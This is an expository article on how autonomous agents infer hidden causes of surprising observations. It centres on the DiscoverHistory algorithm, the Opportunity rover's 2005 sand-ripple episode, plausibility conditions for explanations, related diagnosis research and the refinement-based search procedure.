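# Abductive explanation of anomalies in autonomous agents

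## Why an agent that is surprised must look for a hidden cause

An autonomous agent, whether a robot or a program in a simulation, acts on an incomplete picture of the world because its sensors detect only part of it. Eventually it observes something that contradicts its expectations, which researchers call an anomaly, a discrepancy or a surprise. In abductive explanation, the agent tries to infer what unseen events would explain the observation. Most work on this comes from planning, the branch of AI that studies how a program can work out a course of action from a description of its world.

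A case from Mars shows the reasoning well, although people did it rather than a program. On April 26, 2005, NASA's rover Opportunity began a 90-metre drive over a plain of windblown ripples. About 40 metres in, its wheels started to slip. According to NASA JPL's *Rover Team Tests Mars Moves on Earth*, they kept turning for the remaining distance while the rover barely inched forward, and it stopped only when a turn at the end of the drive went wrong. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, explains that on a "blind" drive of this kind the rover estimated its position from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, and that neither Mars rover could detect slippery sand onboard. Opportunity therefore calculated that it was making good progress. The operators saw in its pictures that the churned tracks behind it were 2 metres long, although the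 wheels had turned enough for 50.

The Mars rover Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple that had looked like all the others. Two days after the accident, Rayl (2005) reported in *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* that the team was trying to work out what was different about this ripple and how to get the rover out. The second answer depended on the first. Engineers dug a test rover into the sand they already had at the laboratory, but it drove out easily even when belly-deep, so that sand was a poor stand-in for the material holding Opportunity. They then mixed something finer and looser from play sand, diatomaceous earth and powdered mortar clay. They compared it with the photographs and found that, like the soil on Mars, it stuck to the wheels when they dug in but not when they only rolled over it. Tests on this mixture produced an escape strategy. NASA JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls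 Free on Mars* reports that the wheels then turned through 192 metres before the rover advanced one metre, and by June 4 it was out.

Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012) take this episode as their model in *DISCOVERHISTORY*. The operators, who could not fully observe the rover's surroundings, explained its lack of progress by assuming loose soil and used that assumption to make a new plan. The paper is named after its program, DiscoverHistory, which searches for such explanations automatically.

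### What the agent sees and what it takes for granted

A planning program represents the world as a list of propositions, such as "the rover is at location L0" or "there is a sand pit at L0". A state marks each proposition as true or false. An action is a change the agent chooses to make. It has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. An event also has preconditions and effects, but it happens automatically as soon as its preconditions hold. One action can set off an event whose effects set off another event, and the agent receives its next observation only after the chain ends.

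An agent's domain model describes all the actions and events that can occur, with their conditions and effects. The agent plans by using the model to search for a sequence of actions whose predicted results, including any triggered events, lead from the current state to a goal. It can also use the model to explain an observation by searching for what could have led to it, which Molineaux and colleagues describe as planning in reverse.

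Events are modelled separately from actions because, as Molineaux and colleagues point out, a modeller who wrote every consequence into the actions would have to foresee every series of events that might follow each one, and the model would grow exponentially with the number of events. Their events are deterministic. Given the complete state, an event either must happen or cannot, so an agent can work out after the fact exactly when an unseen event must have occurred. All unpredictability then comes from what the agent does not know about the state rather than from chance. This simplifies real terrain a good deal. Maimone and colleagues found slip extremely hard to predict wherever the ground mixed rock with loose soil, and a rule that "a sand pit stops a rover" leaves this out.

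An observation covers only some of the propositions. Where the agent's observations do not reveal the full state, the environment is partially observable, and a fact that the agent cannot observe directly is a hidden fact. Molineaux and Aha (2014), in *Learning Unknown Event Models*, put this in mathematical form. Let S be the set of states, A the actions, E the events and O the possible observations. Then

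γ: S × (A ∪ E) → S

gives the state that results when an action or event occurs, and

ω: S → O

gives what the agent observes in each state. In a partially observable environment ω sends many states to the same observation, so the agent cannot run it backwards. The numbers get large quickly. One of the test worlds for DiscoverHistory is a grid of 6 × 6 locations, any of which may contain a sand pit that the rover cannot see. The pits alone allow 2³⁶ arrangements, about 69 billion, all of which look the same to a rover that has not yet moved.

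No agent can plan separately for every hidden fact. A common solution is the closed-world assumption, under which the agent treats as false whatever it does not know to be true. A rover that plans this way assumes firm ground everywhere. If it instead suspected a pit in every location, it might never move. The assumption suits worlds where the relevant hidden facts are rarely true. The agent uses the assumed state and the domain model to predict the result of each action, and this prediction is its expectation. When a hidden fact that the agent assumed was false is true, the expectation can fail, and the failure may be the only sign of that fact the agent ever gets.

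### Reasoning back from the surprise

The agent now needs to infer a hypothesis that would account for what it observed. This is abduction, and an oven clock can illustrate how it differs from deduction and induction. Suppose the clock blinks after every power cut.

- Deduction: the power failed last night, so the clock will be blinking this morning. If the rule and the fact are true, the conclusion has to be.
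- Induction: after each of the last six power cuts the clock was blinking, so power cuts make it blink. Several cases support a general rule.
- Abduction: the clock is blinking this morning, and a power cut would account for that, so the power probably failed while everyone was asleep.

The abductive conclusion, that the power failed, is about a particular event that nobody saw. It can be wrong, because someone may have unplugged the oven to clean behind it. It also gives a reason to check the freezer, which the observation alone does not.

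The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it "hypothetic inference" in writings that began in 1867. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) stress that Peirce meant more than a single step of logic. The reasoner started from something surprising, drew on knowledge from outside the given premises, and continued to inquire, keeping a hypothesis only until experience contradicted it or suggested a better one. Later writers reduced the idea to a schema, and Hoffman and colleagues give John and Susan Josephson's version: if D is a collection of observations, hypothesis H would explain D if H were true, and no other hypothesis explains D as well, then H is probably true.

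A program can apply much of this directly, with the anomaly as the surprising D and the domain model as the outside knowledge. The third line of the schema is harder, because the program must compare hypotheses, and an observation such as "the rover has not moved" usually fits several. A program can also treat its explanations as tentative, as Peirce did. For example, the agent that Molineaux and colleagues built on DiscoverHistory can withdraw an earlier assumption when later observations make it untenable.

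### The goal-driven autonomy cycle

An explanation is useful to an agent because of what the agent does with it. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) proposed goal-driven autonomy, a design in which an agent reasons about its own goals. The design divides the work between a planner and a controller. They built it into ARTUE, an agent that chooses new goals in response to unexpected events.

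The planner receives the domain model, the current state and the active goal. It returns a list of actions and a matching list of expectations, which Molineaux and Aha write as a₁, …, aₙ and x₁, …, xₙ. Each xᵢ is the state that should hold after action aᵢ, and the last one must satisfy the goal. A conventional planner could return only the actions, but here the controller needs the expectations to compare with its observations.

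The controller sends the actions out for execution one at a time, and its own reasoning has four parts.

1. It detects anomalies by comparing each new observation with the expectation for that moment.
2. If it finds a mismatch, it explains it. The input is the whole history of actions and observations so far as well as the mismatch, because the cause may lie several steps back.
3. It forms a goal that suits the explained situation.
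4. It manages the set of goals, deciding which to pursue now and which to postpone or drop.

The chosen goal goes back to the planner along with the corrected state, and the cycle starts again. Suppose a rover is ordered to drive from L0 to L1. The planner's expectation is "at L1" but the observation is "at L0", so the controller hypothesises a sand pit at L0. It forms the goal of freeing the rover and postpones the delivery at L1 until that is done.

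The operators of Opportunity went through much the same steps by hand. They set aside the drive south and adopted a new goal, getting all six wheels back on top of the sand. Once the rover was free, they added another, examining the ripple so that they could drive more safely afterwards. They also improved detection, which had been the weakest part of the cycle. An agent can only explain the anomalies it notices, and Opportunity, which estimated its position from its wheels, had missed this one for some 50 metres. Maimone and colleagues write that from then on, blind drives over sand would initially run for at most 5 metres. Then the rover would take a 20-centimetre step and measure from camera images whether it had really moved. The check caught the problem on several later drives before the rover could dig itself in, and driving resumed a day later, whereas the escape in 2005 had taken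 39 Martian days.

In the cycle, the agent explains an anomaly before it forms a goal because the right goal can depend on the anomaly's cause. A rover that has failed to move may be in a pit, or it may have run out of energy. In the test world for DiscoverHistory, a rover can dig itself out of a pit, but digging uses so much energy that it is about the worst response if the rover has actually run out of energy.

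### Why a fresh plan may not be enough

When a plan fails, an agent can take the latest observation as its new starting point and plan again, without working out what went wrong. This takes less work than looking for a hidden cause, and much planning research has pursued it.

Under that procedure, the rover at L0 tries to move east to L1 and finds itself still at L0. The new observation places the rover at L0 but doesn't mention a pit, because pits are hidden, so under the closed-world assumption the replanner concludes that there is no pit. In its model, a rover on firm ground moves when told to, so the best plan is still the one that just failed. A more careful replanner might rule out the eastward move and take a northern route, but that route also begins with driving out of L0, so the pit blocks that too. Replanning never adds the pit to the planner's input. An agent that explains the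 failure adds "there is a sand pit at L0" to its state, which gives the planner a reason to begin by digging, an action that takes considerable effort and is pointless on firm ground.

To measure how much difference this makes in practice, Molineaux and colleagues compared their agent with a copy that had explanation removed. The copy replanned whenever a prediction failed, using the latest observation plus any hidden facts consistent with the events it had predicted so far. They tested both agents on 25 random problems in each of two simulated worlds. In the first, three rovers had to cross the 6 × 6 grid, where sand, pits and compass-disturbing wind each lay hidden at a location with probability 0.1. In the second, three satellites had to photograph a set of targets despite unseen supernovas, fuel leaks and motor faults, with the probability set at 0.3.

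| World | Goals achieved by replanning only | Goals achieved with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Satellites | 52.5% | 76.0% |

Both differences were statistically significant. A further experiment varied the amount of hidden trouble in the rover world. With no hidden trouble, both agents achieved every goal, so replanning is adequate when nothing relevant is hidden. At a probability of 0.3, both did worse than before, but the explaining agent achieved goals 50% more often than the other agent.

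Since the two agents differed only in whether they explained, the gain came from explanation. It is harder to judge how far the gain generalises, because the authors designed both worlds so that hidden facts would trigger events, which is when explanation ought to help. They also compared their agent with no outside system, because they knew of none that could operate in those worlds. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* offers some support from a different setting. It reports that ARTUE outperformed both a planner that planned once in advance and a replanner that reacted to discrepancies, in scenarios that required reasoning about unobserved objects and facts. That comparison tests the whole cycle, including the choice of new goals, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from explanation alone.

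Replanning still has the advantage that it doesn't require the agent to identify the cause correctly. If a gust of wind has pushed a robot off course and then died down, the robot only needs to know where it is now. Explanation becomes worthwhile when the cause persists and the agent can't observe it.

### Explaining the world and explaining oneself

"Explanation" has another, probably more familiar, meaning in AI today. Explainable AI aims to make a system's behaviour intelligible to people, such as why a program refused a loan or why a robot turned left. According to Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024), in *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation*, explainable AI mostly explains the system itself, whereas the kind of explanation they want describes the agent's environment in a way that lets the agent derive plans from it.

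Abductive explanation of anomalies is an agent's attempt to explain the world to itself so that it can decide what to do next. This is easily confused with explaining its decisions to an operator, because goal-driven agents can do both. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) discusses ARTUE as an explainable agent, and a rover that has inferred a sand pit could cite the pit if an operator asked why it had started digging. The operator needs an account that is understandable and faithful to how the rover reached its decision. The inference about the pit only has to be accurate enough about the ground for the next plan to work, even if no human ever reads it.

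## What counts as an explanation of a surprising observation

To search for hidden causes, a program needs an exact test for whether it has found one. Molineaux and colleagues define an explanation as the full history of what the agent has observed and done since it started, together with any unseen events it believes took place. "There is a sand pit at L0" is therefore only one entry in an explanation.

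The agent keeps such a history even when nothing odd has happened. The history starts with the agent's first observation, and the agent adds each action it takes, the events it predicts and each new observation. An anomaly occurs when the newest observation contradicts the history. The agent then revises the history until everything in it is consistent again.

### The parts of an explanation

Consider a robot that can observe the door in front of it but not the window in the room behind the door. Its domain model contains two actions: opening the door, and waiting, which changes nothing. The model also contains an event in which a draught shuts the door. The event's preconditions are an open door and an open window. The robot sees that the door is shut and opens it. It sees that the door is open, waits, and then finds it shut.

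Everything that happens is an occurrence, and each occurrence has a place in the history, its occurrence point. The notation tᵢ ≺ tⱼ means that the point tᵢ comes before tⱼ. The points have an order but no length in seconds. Molineaux and colleagues distinguish three kinds of occurrence:

- an observation occurrence (obs, t), such as seeing the door open
- an action occurrence (a, t), such as opening it
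- an event occurrence (e, t), such as the draught shutting it.

An explanation is a pair χ = (C, R). C is a finite set of occurrences that must include every observation the agent has made and every action it has taken, and may include any number of events. R is a partial ordering of these occurrences, since their order sometimes makes no difference. If a light bulb also failed somewhere in the building while the robot waited, the robot would not need to decide whether it failed before the draught.

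For each occurrence, the model also specifies which propositions must be true immediately before it and which are true immediately after. For an action or event, these are its preconditions and effects. For an observation, the two sets are the same, since looking at a door does not move it. An occurrence is relevant to a proposition if it requires the proposition to have a certain value or sets its value.

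An inconsistency is a triple (p, o, o′), where p is a proposition and o and o′ are occurrences, such that

- p is false immediately after o
- p must be true immediately before o′
- no occurrence relevant to p lies between them.

The robot's history contains an inconsistency because "the door is shut" is false after the second observation and true at the third, and the wait in between does not affect the door. A single surprise can produce several inconsistencies. When a rover expects to reach L1 but finds itself at L0, its history contains a predicted event that put it at L1 and removed it from L0. The new observation contradicts both effects, so the agent must remove two inconsistencies.

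Molineaux and colleagues call what sets off an event its proximate cause. This is an occurrence that makes at least one of the event's preconditions true, with no other occurrence between the two. If the door is already open and someone opens the window, the proximate cause of the draught is the opening of the window, even though the open door is just as necessary.

Only events need a proximate cause. Molineaux and Aha (2015), in *Continuous Explanation Generation in a Multi-Agent Domain*, extended the model to cover exogenous actions, which other agents choose. Such an action happens when its performer intends it, so it may occur whenever its preconditions hold. Hidden facts about the initial state don't need a cause either, because they were already true when the history began. Molineaux and Aha use the term "assumptions" for both exogenous actions and these initial facts.

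### Four conditions for a plausible explanation

An explanation is plausible if it meets four conditions.

1. It contains no inconsistencies. This excludes a history in which the door goes from open to shut and nothing shuts it.
2. Every event in it has a proximate cause. This excludes events that come from nowhere, and also events that come late, when their preconditions have already held for some time.
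3. Occurrences at the same point do not conflict in what they require or in what they bring about. A colleague cannot push the door open at the very point where a draught shuts it.
4. If all the preconditions of an event hold at some point, the event occurs at that point. This excludes a history in which the door and the window both stand open and no draught follows.

The 2015 version adds three requirements. The order of occurrences must be complete, so that for any two, either one comes first or they are simultaneous. Any action that the agent did not take must belong to another agent. The explanation must name everyone and everything involved, so "somebody opened the window" is not enough until the robot decides who it was. Molineaux and Aha also define a looser kind of plausibility that temporarily allows such gaps.

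"Plausible" here means coherent, which is much weaker than likely. A history in which a colleague opens the window, shuts it and opens it again can satisfy every condition, even though the first two steps are unnecessary. None of the conditions measures probability, so the agent needs another way to choose among the histories that satisfy them.

### Was the window open all along?

The robot could start by inserting a draught between its last two observations. This removes the contradiction at the door but creates one at the window, because the robot assumes that the hidden window is shut, and a draught can occur only if it is open. Molineaux and Aha also count such a clash between a precondition and a default assumption as an inconsistency.

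The obvious repair, assuming that the window was open from the start, fails as an explanation even though it meets condition 1: every precondition of the draught holds and no inconsistency remains. The robot itself had opened the door earlier. The door and the window were then both open, so by condition 4 a draught must have shut the door immediately, before the robot's next look. But the robot looked and saw the door open, so adding this draught produces a new inconsistency.

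The later draught also breaks condition 2. It comes after the wait, which changed neither the door nor the window, so nothing triggered it. If the draught came straight after the robot saw the open door, the observation itself would fit the wording of the definition of a proximate cause, but condition 4 would still rule out this case because the draught would be overdue.

The window was therefore shut when the robot opened the door, and something changed at the window afterwards. If a colleague can open windows in the domain model, the following history meets all four conditions.

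| Point | Occurrence | Door afterwards | Window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | The robot observes that the door is shut | shut | shut (assumed) |
| t₁ | The robot opens the door | open | shut |
| t₂ | The robot observes that the door is open | open | shut |
| t₃ | The robot waits | open | shut |
| t₄ | A colleague opens the window | open | open |
| t₅ | A draught shuts the door | shut | open |
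| t₆ | The robot observes that the door is shut | shut | open |

The 2012 model had no exogenous actions. To explain an open window under that model, the robot would need an event that opens windows, and that event would need its own proximate cause. Every chain of events would have to lead back to the initial state or to something the robot did. If the domain model contained no such event, the robot would find no plausible explanation.

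A shorter and equally plausible history is that a colleague shut the door by hand. The two histories call for different behaviour. If a colleague shut the door, the robot can open it again. If the window is open, a draught will shut the door every time the robot opens it, until someone closes the window.

### Why events are deterministic

The robot can rule out an open window at t₂ only because the draught is deterministic and occurs as soon as its preconditions are met. The door was still open at t₂, so the window was shut then, although the robot has never seen it. If an open window shut the door only sometimes, the robot could suppose that the window had been open all morning and that the draught happened to arrive during the wait. The robot also has far fewer histories to consider, because the draught can only come directly after whatever met the last of its preconditions.

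Treating the draught as an event also keeps the domain model small, because the modeller describes it only once. A slamming door can set off an alarm, which can bring a guard who locks up. Without events, the modeller would have to write that whole chain into every action that opens a door or a window.

A model of explanation built on strict rules has no room for exceptions that the modeller did not foresee. Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, argue that nearly all everyday explanations have exceptions. A sprinkler explains wet grass well enough, although a tarpaulin may have covered the grass or the water pressure may have dropped. The modeller could add "no tarpaulin" and "enough pressure" to the rule, but then the reasoner would have to know that each condition holds. Sometimes nobody can list all the conditions, or the process is random. Boutilier and Becher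 propose a looser definition, in which A explains B if coming to believe A would be enough to make the agent believe B, even where exceptions remain possible.

A deterministic event has to be modelled in the way they criticise. The effect of a real draught depends on the wind, the weight of the door and whether a chair is in the way. Each of these has to become a precondition, and those the robot can't see become further hidden facts about which it must make assumptions. A modeller can imitate chance with a hidden fact such as "the wind is strong enough", but then also has to explain why the wind changes. Methods that assign probabilities to outcomes avoid this problem, but they have to keep track of many possible states of the world.

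Timing is also a weak point. Events in this model happen immediately, and Molineaux and colleagues left events that take time to future work. Suppose a real draught needs a minute to swing the door shut. The window could then have been open from the start, in which case the robot's conclusion that it was shut at t₂ would be false. The error would come from the robot's domain model, since its reasoning would still be valid.

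### What is broken and what happened

AI researchers had worked on a similar problem, called diagnosis, for decades. In *Multi-agent Epistemic Explanatory Diagnosis via Reasoning about Actions*, Yu, Wen and Liu (2013) trace its theoretical foundation to a 1987 paper by Raymond Reiter. The diagnoser has a description of how a working system behaves and an observation that does not fit it, and must find the faulty components.

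McIlraith's *Incorporating Action into Diagnostic Problem Solving* uses the example of a flashlight whose battery, bulb and the connection between them can each fail. Someone has switched it on, but it stays dark. In consistency-based diagnosis, a set of faults is a diagnosis if assuming those faults removes the contradiction between the description of the system and the observation. Assuming that one or more of the three parts are broken does this, so there are seven diagnoses.

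In abductive diagnosis, the assumed faults and the system description must together imply the observation, not just allow it. If the description includes only the rule that a working flashlight gives light, a broken bulb makes darkness possible but does not imply it, so the modeller has to add rules about how broken parts behave. Boutilier and Becher distinguish faults that entail an observation from faults that merely excuse it. Explanations in DiscoverHistory meet the stricter standard because the occurrences in them must produce what the agent observed.

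Neither form of diagnosis fits the door well, because the door and the window both work as they should. McIlraith therefore introduced explanatory diagnosis, which looks for what happened, and Yu and colleagues credit a 1998 paper of McIlraith's with formally characterising it. In the earlier work, an explanatory diagnosis is a sequence of actions α₁, …, αₖ that starts from a state in which all the components work normally. Each action must be possible when its turn comes, and the observation must hold after the last one. For a flashlight that was on and has gone dark, five single actions qualify: someone turned it off, opened it, dropped it, soaked it or crushed the bulb. Knowing what happened can matter for the repair. McIlraith points out that if a television has stopped working because it fell on the floor, many of its parts may be broken.

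This is very close to what DiscoverHistory looks for, but the two approaches can disagree about the same evidence. Molineaux and colleagues note that work on diagnosis had traditionally represented exogenous events as actions by another agent or by nature. Such actions are optional, so the window could be open from the start and the draught could still come only after the robot has seen the open door. An explanatory diagnosis of this kind could therefore accept a window that was open from the start, which condition 4 excludes. Which answer is better depends on how draughts behave. If they are erratic, treating them as optional is safer. If an open window reliably shuts the door, treating draughts as optional discards what the robot could have learned from seeing the door stay open.

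Explanatory diagnosis can also be treated as a planning problem. A planner searches for actions that lead from a known state to a goal, so it can find a diagnosis if the observation takes the place of the goal. In *Diagnosis as Planning Revisited*, Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2010) established this correspondence formally and extended it to cover incomplete information about the initial state and preferences among diagnoses. Fast, general planning programs could therefore be used for diagnosis, and in their benchmark experiments, planners outperformed a leading diagnosis engine.

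Yu and colleagues point out that an observation, unlike a goal, which may be impossible to reach, has already happened, so some sequence of actions must lead to it unless the problem is misspecified. In their example of diagnosis, Ann returns to her office and finds her watch missing from her drawer. One solution is that Bob moved it to the desk and then to his own drawer. Another is that he took it out, put it back and took it out again, so explanatory diagnosis, like plausibility in DiscoverHistory, needs a separate rule to exclude pointless steps.

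DiscoverHistory also reuses the planner's domain model, but Molineaux and colleagues needed two abilities that earlier diagnosis systems did not provide. Their program has to reject any history in which an event should have happened and didn't, and it has to be able to withdraw an event it accepted earlier.

Diagnosis can also apply to the agent's own plan. Roos and Witteveen, in *Diagnosis of plan execution and the executing agent*, explain a deviation by marking some of the plan's actions as having gone wrong. That would suit a robot whose gripper had slipped off the handle. In the door example, however, the robot saw that its action had succeeded, and its only other action was to wait.

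A planner that replans when a causal link breaks makes no diagnosis. A causal link joins an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact, such as opening a door and then driving through it. The planner reacts when an observation shows that the fact no longer holds. If the robot no longer needed the door, no link would break, so it would ignore the shut door and miss the only sign that the window is open. If it still needed the door, it would keep opening it in vain, like the replanning rover in its pit.

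### Diagnosing histories in 2025 and 2026

Control engineers study a similar problem, the diagnosis of discrete-event systems, which move from state to state in steps. A diagnoser usually observes some events and infers others, such as faults. Molineaux and Aha instead assume that the agent observes only parts of states, and never events or other agents' actions. They also separate actions from events, so that the agent can tell which agent was responsible for what and predict the consequences that had to follow.

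Researchers are still extending this work. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (August 2026) deals with observations that arrive late, whereas in DiscoverHistory each observation arrives as soon as the chain of events has ended. dblp's *36th DX 2025* (2025) lists the papers from the 2025 conference on diagnosis, including a framework for detecting faults in heating and ventilation systems over time and a study of whether large language models can handle diagnostic concepts.

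Sometimes an agent cannot infer a hidden event in time, however well it reasons. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a system that gives one signal while it is healthy and, after an error, eventually switches to another for good. An observer will always find out about the error eventually, but the healthy signal may continue for any finite time first. However long the observer has waited, still seeing that signal does not prove that no error has occurred. Similarly, if the window opened while the door was shut, the robot would have no sign of the draught until someone next opened the door.

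Another line of research starts from a complete history and looks for the cause within it. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) builds on a definition by which the primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true, provided no later action undid the effect. In the paper's example, a power plant's cooling system fails, engineers repair it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the plant having no cooling. The repair is an indirect cause, because the system could not have failed again without it. Khan and colleagues extend the definition to quantities that change continuously, such as a core temperature that climbs at 35, 55 or 100 degrees per second depending on what has failed. Such gradual change is hard to express in a model where every event is immediate.

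*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) also defines causes within a given history, by considering what would have happened otherwise. All of this work assumes the history is already known, whereas DiscoverHistory has to construct it. One program could propose what happened and another could then identify the cause. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) considers the related question of which actions would have changed an outcome, and calls for further formal study of how this relates to diagnosis that works by conjecturing actions.

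The newest large body of work concerns agents built on language models. When a team of such agents fails at a task, developers want to know which agent was responsible and at which step the failure became inevitable. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three systems and had experts label the responsible component and the decisive step. Their default method, in which a language model searches the full record of a run, identified the component in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the information about the system's setup, accuracy fell to 54% for the component and 17% for the step. A version that could also test alternatives by rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%. The models they compared date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

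These diagnosers have an easier starting point than the robot at the door, because the log contains most of what happened, but they still often pick the wrong step. Part of the difficulty may be that, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues, a failure often has several defensible attributions. The paper reports that language models do well when researchers sample their answers several times and accept more than one. New methods continue to appear. *CoLFA* (2026) proposes a lightweight one and cites *Abduct, act, predict*, a 2025 paper by West and colleagues.

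## How DiscoverHistory searches for an explanation

DiscoverHistory starts with the history the agent already has and repairs it. Even after a surprise, most of that history is usually right. For example, a rover that expected to reach L1 but finds itself at L0 did start at L0 and did receive a command to drive east. The program therefore makes small changes, which Molineaux and colleagues call refinements, one at a time until the history meets the four conditions for plausibility or the program reaches a limit on the number of changes.

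### The search procedure

The program applies the same procedure to every history it considers:

1. List the inconsistencies.
2. Pick one.
3. Find every refinement that would remove it, and make a separate copy of the history for each.
4. Repeat the procedure on each copy.
5. Once a copy has no inconsistencies left, check it for events that lack a cause and for events that should have happened but are missing.

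The program can pick any inconsistency in step 2, because it eventually has to remove all of them. The 2012 version picks one arbitrarily. The choice affects how long the search takes but not whether its results are correct. However, the program has to try every refinement of the inconsistency it picks, because different refinements describe different pasts, and if it skipped one, it might miss what really happened.

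A refinement often affects more than the inconsistency it removes. Removing a wrongly predicted event can resolve several inconsistencies at once, and adding an event can create new ones. A refined copy may therefore contain more inconsistencies than the original and still be only one or two refinements from a good explanation.

In step 5, the program discards the copy if an event has no proximate cause, as it would with the late draught in the door example. If an event is missing, the program adds it. If the new event contradicts a later observation, the copy goes back to step 1. Otherwise the copy is plausible, and the program returns it.

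The remaining condition is that simultaneous occurrences must not conflict. DiscoverHistory assumes that the original history meets this condition, and maintains it by removing any event that contradicts a new addition.

The printed pseudocode has a small error that matters for implementation. It puts finished explanations in the same set as half-repaired copies and returns the whole set, although the accompanying description makes clear that only the plausible ones count.

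### Three ways to remove an inconsistency

In an inconsistency (p, o, o′), the occurrence o leaves p false and the later occurrence o′ needs it to be true.

An event between o and o′ may have made p true, so the program can add one. It tries every event in the domain model that could make p true, in every gap between the two occurrences. If two kinds of event could have shut a door, and either could have happened in any of three gaps, the program makes six copies of the history. Each added event also has its own preconditions, which may conflict with the rest of the history.

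If o or o′ is an event, the agent may have been wrong to think that it happened, so the program can remove it. If a deterministic event didn't occur, at least one of its preconditions must have been false, because it has to occur whenever they all hold. The program has to specify which one was false, so it makes one copy of the history for each precondition and replaces the event in that copy with a placeholder. The placeholder has no effects, but it requires that precondition to be false, which also stops the program from putting the event back later.

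As printed, the 2012 paper's rule forbids the program to remove any event that was in the history when the search began. This would rule out the removal in the paper's own example, where the predicted move was there from the start. Molineaux and Aha state the rule more clearly in their 2015 version. The program never removes observations or the agent's own actions, because these are certain. It also never removes an event that it added earlier in the same search, since it could otherwise add and remove the same event forever. It can remove events that the agent predicted before the search began.

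The remaining option is to change an assumption about the initial state. This works only if p is a hidden fact and o is the initial observation, so that nothing has affected p since the start. The program adds a special event at the very beginning, with no preconditions and p as its only effect. This cannot create a new inconsistency, because o′ is the first occurrence for which p matters, but the checks in step 5 may still find that p would have triggered some other event later in the history.

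### Explaining why the rover did not move

Molineaux and colleagues illustrate the search with a rover that doesn't know its wheel is stuck. The rover observes that it is at L0 and carries out a command to drive east to L1. In its domain model, an event called Rover-Moves changes the rover's location once it is attempting to move, so the agent predicts this event and adds it to the history. The next observation places the rover at L0, which contradicts both effects of the move and produces one inconsistency about L0 and another about L1.

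Suppose the program picks the inconsistency about L1. Something might have taken the rover away from L1 again, so the program tries adding a second Rover-Moves event just before the last observation. But Rover-Moves requires the rover to be attempting to move east. That attempt ends once the rover has moved, and the rover received only one command, so the second move creates a new inconsistency. The move also wouldn't help much, because driving east from L1 takes the rover further from L0.

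The program also tries removing the predicted move. This resolves both original inconsistencies, because nothing else contradicts the rover being at L0. The program must then explain why the move didn't happen. Two of the move's preconditions are that the rover is at L0 and that there is no pit at L0, and the program creates a separate copy of the history for each.

In the copy where the rover was not at L0, the placeholder contradicts the observation made just before the command. To resolve this contradiction, the program would need to find a way for the rover to leave L0 unnoticed and then return. In the copy where there was a pit at L0, the placeholder contradicts only the agent's default assumption that there are no pits. Pits are hidden, and nothing since the initial observation has affected whether there is one at L0, so the program can assume that the pit was there from the beginning,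 which removes the last inconsistency.

| Point | History before the search | History after the search |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | No pit at L0 (assumed) | A pit at L0 (assumed) |
| tᵢ | The rover observes that it is at L0 | Unchanged |
| tᵢ₊₁ | The rover tries to drive east to L1 | Unchanged |
| tᵢ₊₂ | The rover moves from L0 to L1 | The rover doesn't move, because of the pit |
| tᵢ₊₃ | The rover observes that it is at L0 | Unchanged |

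The repair takes two refinements. The program inferred the pit without direct evidence of sand, because a pit was the only hidden condition that could have stopped the move. If the domain model had also required a working motor, and motor faults were hidden too, the search would have produced a second explanation of the same length, and these observations would give no reason to prefer either one.

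Other surprises take longer to explain. In the simulated world Molineaux and colleagues used for testing, wind can confuse a rover's compass and send it in the wrong direction. If a rover sets off east and ends up to the north, removing the predicted move isn't enough, because the rover did move. The program would also have to add a move to the north and account for the faulty compass, perhaps by assuming wind at a location the rover passed through earlier.

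### Fewest changes first

Most surprises have many possible explanations, some very elaborate. Molineaux and colleagues define the better of two explanations as the one that takes fewer refinements to reach from the original history. The program finds the best ones by iterative deepening. It first looks for explanations that need one refinement, then starts again with a limit of two, then three, and so on. It stops at the first limit that yields a plausible explanation and returns all the explanations it finds at that limit. For the stuck rover, it would find the pit at a limit of two, after finding nothing at a limit of one.

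Starting again each time repeats some work, but usually not much, because most of the histories lie at the deepest level. In return, the program doesn't have to keep every half-repaired history in memory.

The program counts an assumed hidden fact as one refinement, even when step 5 then adds five events that follow from it. This seems sensible, since the five events are not separate guesses. The count also ignores how likely each change is, so one far-fetched assumption ranks above two ordinary ones.

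Earlier mistakes can also persist, because the program counts changes from the agent's current history, which may contain a wrong assumption from an earlier surprise. Correcting that assumption uses up at least one refinement, while keeping it uses none.

The search could in principle go on for a very long time. Molineaux and colleagues give its maximum depth as |C| × (2|E|)², where C is the set of occurrences in the history and E is the set of all possible event occurrences. With ten occurrences and twenty possible events, the maximum depth is 16,000 refinements in a row. They give the maximum branching factor, the most copies a single history can produce, as |E|. This can hold only if the same event in two different gaps counts as two occurrences, because the program makes a copy for each gap.

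In the experiments with DiscoverHistory, the search stopped at seven refinements. The amount of work depends heavily on the branching factor. With two copies per history, there are 2⁷ = 128 histories at the seventh level, but with ten there are ten million. Molineaux and Aha report that a branching factor of two to ten is typical for an extended version of the program that they tested in 2014.

The extended version could search much deeper. In Molineaux and Aha's *Learning Models for Predicting Surprising Events*, its limit was 20 refinements, and each search took less than 60 seconds. In the 2014 experiments, the limit was 50, and each search took less than 600 seconds. Even with only two copies per history, a full search to depth 50 would produce about 10¹⁵ histories at the last level. The program could have examined at most a tiny fraction of them in 600 seconds, so the searches must have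 ended long before the worst case.

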